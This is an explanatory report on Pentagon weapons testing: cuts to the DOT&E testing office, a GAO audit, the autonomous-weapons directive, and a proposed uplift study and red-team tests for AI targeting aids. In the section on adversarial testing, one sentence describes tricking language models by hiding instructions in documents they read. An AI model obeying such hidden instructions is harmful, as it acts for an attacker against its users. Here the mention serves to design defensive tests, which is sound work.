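Congress created the office after trouble with the Bradley, an armoured infantry carrier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) explains that the Army had no full test programme for the Bradley until late in its development. The vehicle could not meet its requirements for weight, crossing water and troop capacity.

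The contractor and the officers who manage a weapons programme usually want it to continue, which gives them a reason to avoid demanding tests. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, works for neither. The armed services run most tests, but DOT&E approves the test plans for major programmes, evaluates results and reports to Congress every year. William LaPlante, who oversaw weapons purchases in the Biden administration, called the office "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly.

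Engineers who run a contractor's test can choose the weather, adjust the software between runs and repeat a run that went wrong. The law requires realistic combat conditions for an operational test but does not list them, so planners have to decide which weather, jamming and enemy tactics a weapon is likely to face. The law also bars the contractor's staff from taking part in the operational test of a major programme unless they would do the same job in combat, and a computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test. The Air Force's DASH experiments would not have qualified because developers sat beside the battle managers and improved the code.

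DOT&E also checks whether a test includes enough runs and whether the data support the conclusions, according to Greg Zacharias, its former chief scientist. But it has no veto. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites the KC-46 tanker's remote viewing system, which needed a substantial redesign, as the kind of problem the office should prevent. DOT&E existed throughout the plane's development, but the Air Force still bought the tanker.

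### How many people the office lost

Accounts of the cut range from about half to about 80% because people counted different things. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) both draw on *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress.

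| Who is in the count | Before | After | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30, later 45 | Defense News |
| Civilian posts with somebody in them | 106 | Not given | Breaking Defense |
| Authorised civilian posts in the units that GAO lists | 89 | 30, later 45 | GAO |
| Staff, including military | About 94 | 46 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |

Going from 126 to 30 is a 76% cut, and going from 94 to 46 is a 51% cut. The 46 people who were to stay were 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. Zacharias spoke of an 80% cut because he also counted the office's 100 to 200 contractors. If the office had 150 contractors, the total would have fallen from 244 to 46, or by 81%.

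The figure of 89 is the sum of the units in GAO's appendix, which may leave out units that the reorganisation abolished. The figures of 94 and 106 are inconsistent, because the 94 includes military staff and should be the larger of the two. The 94 comes from press coverage at the time of the order and may use a narrower definition. Authorised civilian posts give the clearest comparison. By January 2026 the office had 45, which was 64% fewer than before the order.

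The cuts reduced the land warfare unit from 19 posts to 5, but the cyber assessments unit only from 10 to 9.

### What the auditors found

In GAO's audit, published on 30 June 2026, the remaining staff said they had more programmes to assess, some in fields they did not know well. Defense News mentions gaps in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that defeated many drones in Ukraine. The office's deputy directors had also lost a rank roughly equal to that of a two-star general, which presumably makes it harder for them to tell a general that a weapon has failed.

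The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. (Breaking Defense wrote that 90 programmes came off a list of 173, but GAO's table shows that 173 were left.) The drop of 92 overstates the loss of oversight, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed watching. Even with the shorter list, there were 3.8 programmes for each authorised civilian post at the start of 2026, up from 2.1 before the cuts.

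The largest gap is in fast-track programmes, which skip many of the usual purchasing steps to get troops new equipment sooner. In February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on the list, although Congress had given DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them. The law does not explicitly put these programmes under the office. DOT&E staff worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid legally required tests.

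The order also ended contractor support within seven days. GAO found that a stoppage on one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. A reduction in secure office space also made it harder for staff to oversee classified programmes.

GAO identified a risk of undocumented faults but no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. Such a case might take years to appear, because it could be that long before anyone uses a new weapon in combat. DOT&E writes in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it has kept its objectivity and independence. But by May 2026 it had missed a deadline for telling Congress how the reorganisation had affected its testing.

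### Directive 3000.09 and other changes

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets the Pentagon's rules for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It allows such weapons, but three senior officials must approve each one before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially. Testers must gain enough confidence that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Hiding from a detector under a cardboard box, as the Marines did, would be one such countermeasure.

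Some weapons do not need the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for also letting officials waive some reviews. The directive covers only weapons, which would seem to exclude the Maven Smart System, although Maven's recommendations can lead to a strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* suggests treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would close that gap.

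On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December. Yearly reviews make sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but the Pentagon might also use them to remove requirements. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision compressed testing. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego argued that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into harming civilians or allies so that the host country would close its bases to American forces.

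A Senate committee wants to put much of the directive into law. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon record how a system selected its targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would make the Pentagon report incidents and share details of its AI testing with Congress. The committee's draft would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. In the same year, the Pentagon asked Congress to cut DOT&E's budget by two thirds.

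Most of the Pentagon's recent changes favour speed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a board that can waive testing rules not written into law, and a requirement to adopt the newest AI models within 30 days of release. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI, but none existed by August 2026, when the deadlines for all three had passed.

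In November Hegseth issued guidance meant to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to begin work by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists milestones for the command's legal powers, careers in robotics and first commander, but none for testing.

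### When fielding can replace testing

Hegseth has a reasonable argument for speed, because troops are also in danger while they wait for a weapon to be tested. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", he said in November 2025. In other words, the Pentagon would accept more failed purchases so that soldiers are better equipped when they fight. In his order, Hegseth said that DOT&E was doing redundant work that the law did not require, and projected savings of $300 million a year. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who values the office, agreed that its scope had grown and that some scaling back might make sense. Testing is also expensive. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that it accounts for 21% of the development cost of fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons.

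Ukraine is the best example of learning by fielding. It can approve a new drone within weeks, see how it does in combat and drop it if it fails. Steckler puts Ukraine's use at roughly 9,000 drones a day. If a new model made up 1% of these, its users would fly it about 90 times on the first day, enough to estimate a success rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points. After four days, the margin would be about 5 points. Typical users would be making these flights in realistic conditions, and no test range could supply so many trials so quickly.

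The United States has tried something similar with LUCAS, a cheap attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed. Its maker won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later, which is fast by Pentagon standards. Steckler does not give its hit rate.

Whether fielding can replace testing depends on what a failure costs and how soon somebody notices it. Suppose that a fault spoils a share p of all uses, that people use the system r times a day, that each failure has a chance d of alerting them to the fault, and that a repair then takes T days. On average,

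failures before the repair = 1/d + r × p × T

Suppose a type of small drone makes 90 flights a day and crashes on 30% of them, which is 27 crashes a day. If users have an even chance of recognising the fault at each crash, they will lose about two drones before they recognise it and another 378 during the two weeks it takes to fix. At $500 each, those 380 drones would cost $190,000. The failed missions could also lead to deaths, but so could going several months without the drone.

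Suppose a targeting aid is used for 340 strikes a day, the average in the Iran campaign, and a fault makes 1% of them hit the wrong place. People on the ground know at once, but the force that fired may not find out, or may not trace the error to the software. If each wrong strike has a 2% chance of exposing the fault, there will be about 50 wrong strikes before anyone recognises it and another 48 during the repair. The 1% and 2% rates are invented, but the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab school strike took months, even though the strike was known around the world.

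The military also learns nothing about how well a weapon works by fielding one that nobody fires. An interceptor built for a war with China could sit unused for ten years and then fail on the first night of the war. LaPlante and Zacharias therefore want independent testers, because a contractor with a long and valuable programme has little to gain from finding faults.

Testing doesn't catch everything. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Patriot had been tested for decades. It was running in a largely automatic mode, and its operators had learned to trust its output.

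The Pentagon could sensibly give small drones little more than a safety check and keep independent testing for systems whose failures are deadly or hard to see. Hegseth's order instead set the number of posts at the testing office, which then had to decide what it could still oversee. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing rather than gut it. Kane and Chaudhry add that skipping tests can slow adoption, because troops avoid software they don't trust. Maven's first users in Somalia disconnected it.

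### An uplift study for a targeting aid

CSIS wants the Pentagon to routinely run uplift studies, which compare performance on the same military task with and without AI. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) makes the related point that users will judge AI against whatever they had before it. The best-known speed claims for Maven rest on a comparison with a team from 2003. A proper study would compare people working with and without Maven at the same time and on the same kind of files.

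Suppose the Pentagon wants to test a program that helps analysts check proposed targets. It recruits 90 analysts from ordinary units, none of them connected with the developer, and a computer assigns 30 at random to each of three groups. The analysts who will use the program get the same training a normal unit would get.

| Group | Tools | Time per file |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | Current tools | 10 minutes |
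| Aided | Current tools and the aid | 10 minutes |
| Fast | Current tools and the aid | 3 minutes |

The fast group is there because developers sell these programs on speed. An analyst with ten minutes may use the aid to find something odd and then look into it, whereas one with three minutes may just accept its answer. Kane and Chaudhry also want tests of how carefully people check software at wartime speed. They cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, a program that marked some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli officers estimated its error rate at 10%, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. (Israel's military disputes parts of this account.)

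Each analyst in the usual and aided groups judges 50 files, drawn at random from a pool of several hundred. Ten of the 50 contain a planted error, such as a decoy or a barracks that has become a clinic. Each analyst in the fast group works the same hours but judges about 167 files, with the same share of planted errors. The analysts don't know how many files contain errors.

The main outcome is the share of wrong files that analysts approve. The testers also record how many good targets the analysts reject, how long they take on each file and how confident they are. The testers set the correct answers beforehand, and whoever scores the results can't see which group an analyst was in.

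If the usual group approves 20% of the wrong files, the study should have a good chance of noticing an aid that cuts this to 10%. For an 80% chance, the standard formula for comparing two shares gives 199 wrong files in each group. That assumes independent decisions, but a careless analyst will make several of the mistakes. To allow for this, the testers multiply by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong files per analyst and ρ is the correlation between one analyst's decisions. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45 and the requirement rises to 289. Thirty analysts with ten wrong files each provide 300.

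The stopping rule matters because repeatedly checking the results makes a useless aid more likely to pass by chance. If testers check five times and stop at the first result that passes the usual 5% test, a useless aid will pass about 14% of the time. Here the testers check the results once before the end, after half the analysts in each group have finished. They stop early for success only if a useless aid would produce a difference that large less than 0.5% of the time. Otherwise they continue to the end and apply a limit of 4.8%, which keeps the overall risk of passing a useless aid at about 5%.

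The testers also stop halfway through if the aided group's rate of approving wrong files is at least 10 percentage points higher than the usual group's. A harmless aid would fail that check by chance about 4% of the time. They compare the fast group with the usual group only if the aided group has already done better, so that the developer doesn't get two chances to succeed.

Suppose the fast group also approves only 10% of wrong files. The aid has halved the error rate, but each analyst now handles 3.3 times as many files. If 1% of real files are wrong, a staff that checked 1,000 a day without the aid would have approved two wrong ones. With the aid, it would check about 3,300 a day and approve 3.3 wrong ones. If the force strikes everything its staff approves, it would hit more wrong places each day despite the lower error rate, and a commander should know that before raising the tempo.

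The study would take about 750 hours of analysts' time, plus training and the work of preparing the files. Its main weakness is that one file in five is wrong, probably a far higher rate than in a war. People who keep finding errors tend to stay alert, so if the aid does well, the testers could repeat the study with fewer planted errors.

### Harder conditions and shared benchmarks

An aid that helps with clean data might still fail when a link goes down. Testers can check this by giving people the same tasks while jamming the radio, blurring the pictures or adding old records to the database. DOT&E recommends planning the combinations of conditions in advance, a method called design of experiments. In Gen. Simpson's target-recognition test, for example, three things changed at once. Testing all eight combinations of those three factors, with two settings each, could have separated their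 effects.

Testers also need opponents who try to defeat the system. They could give a separate team several days with it and count how many of the team's tricks work. Once the developer has fixed those weaknesses, a different team should try, because the developer will have prepared for the first team's tricks. With language models, the tricks would include hiding instructions in a document that the model reads. Kane and Chaudhry want such tests repeated for every new version.

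Shared benchmarks would be cheaper to run than field tests. CSIS counted 8,208 studies of language-model benchmarks in 2025, up from 54 in 2022, but found that only about 2% concerned defence, mostly cyberattacks and biological threats. It proposes a collection of military tasks that universities, companies and the armed forces would build together. They would have to keep some tasks secret, as the Remote Labor Index does, and have human analysts do the same tasks for comparison. When the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps made such a comparison in 2024, the analysts beat Maven. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon has no independent way to tell whether the gap has closed since.

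A benchmark works best for a single component, such as a program that plans routes. The National Academies distinguish such components from complete systems, like Project Maven, and from teams in which a person and a machine share a task, like a pilot and an aircraft. A fixed set of questions can't measure how well such a team will work, so testing one requires something like the uplift study.

### Access, totals and monitoring

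Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon relies on developers to assess their own products. It often can't use data from its own operations to train AI, because it did not secure the rights in the contract. Contracts would also have to give independent testers access to the version of the product that troops will use and its logs, and the right to report results without the developer's approval. Someone other than the developer should pay the testers, given that Evolv edited the report on its scanners. Kane and Chaudhry suggest that Congress fund laboratories that already do classified work, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

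The Pentagon could require developers to register each test before it begins, to stop unfavourable tests from going unreported. Developers would then have to report how many attempts they made, how many failed, which version they used and what help people gave. Anduril, for example, would have to report the number of launches and crashes alongside its 2,000 flight hours for the Altius.

Monitoring has to continue after the military fields a system, and Directive 3000.09 already requires DOT&E to set standards for it. A separate team could investigate a random sample of strikes, whether or not anyone had complained. If it checked 300 of the 13,000 targets struck in Iran and found that six were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 4.3%, or about 100 to 560 wrong targets in the whole campaign. That range is wide, but nobody outside the Pentagon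 has any such estimate.

Checks like these would also expose faults sooner. In the earlier example, each wrong strike had a 2% chance of revealing the fault in the targeting aid. If a team promptly investigated one strike in ten and always recognised the fault, that chance would rise to about 12%. The expected number of wrong strikes before anyone noticed would then fall from 50 to about eight.

### Secrecy, rare events, updates and cost

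Publishing full test results is risky, since an enemy who learns that a target-recognition system fails in snow can plan attacks for snowy weather. The Pentagon could publish the number of attempts and failures while giving Congress the breakdown by weather and target in a classified report. A programme can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing results, so somebody outside it should decide which details are too dangerous to publish.

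Rare failures are also hard to measure because showing 99% reliability takes about 300 trials without a failure, which is impractical when each trial uses up an expensive missile. Testers can cover more situations with simulations, but DOT&E warns that they must keep comparing the simulated results with physical tests. Even a good simulation includes only the situations its designers thought of. For example, designers can easily add a crowded sky with friendly aircraft to a Patriot simulation now that the problem is known, but they could have missed it before.

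Developers of language models update them every few months, so a careful test may describe a version that troops no longer use. Testers could run the automatic tests on every update and repeat the uplift study only when those results change or the program gets a new task. Units could keep the old version until testing is finished. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up the separate security approval for government networks, which can take 12 to 18 months, but keep an independent test of whether the model does its job.

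Cost will limit all of this testing, because live tests of aircraft and missiles will remain expensive. DOT&E hopes to save time and money by combining contractors' tests with the military's own and using data from both. That could work well for routine measurements such as range or fuel use. For reliability, the contractors would also have to hand over data from their failed runs.
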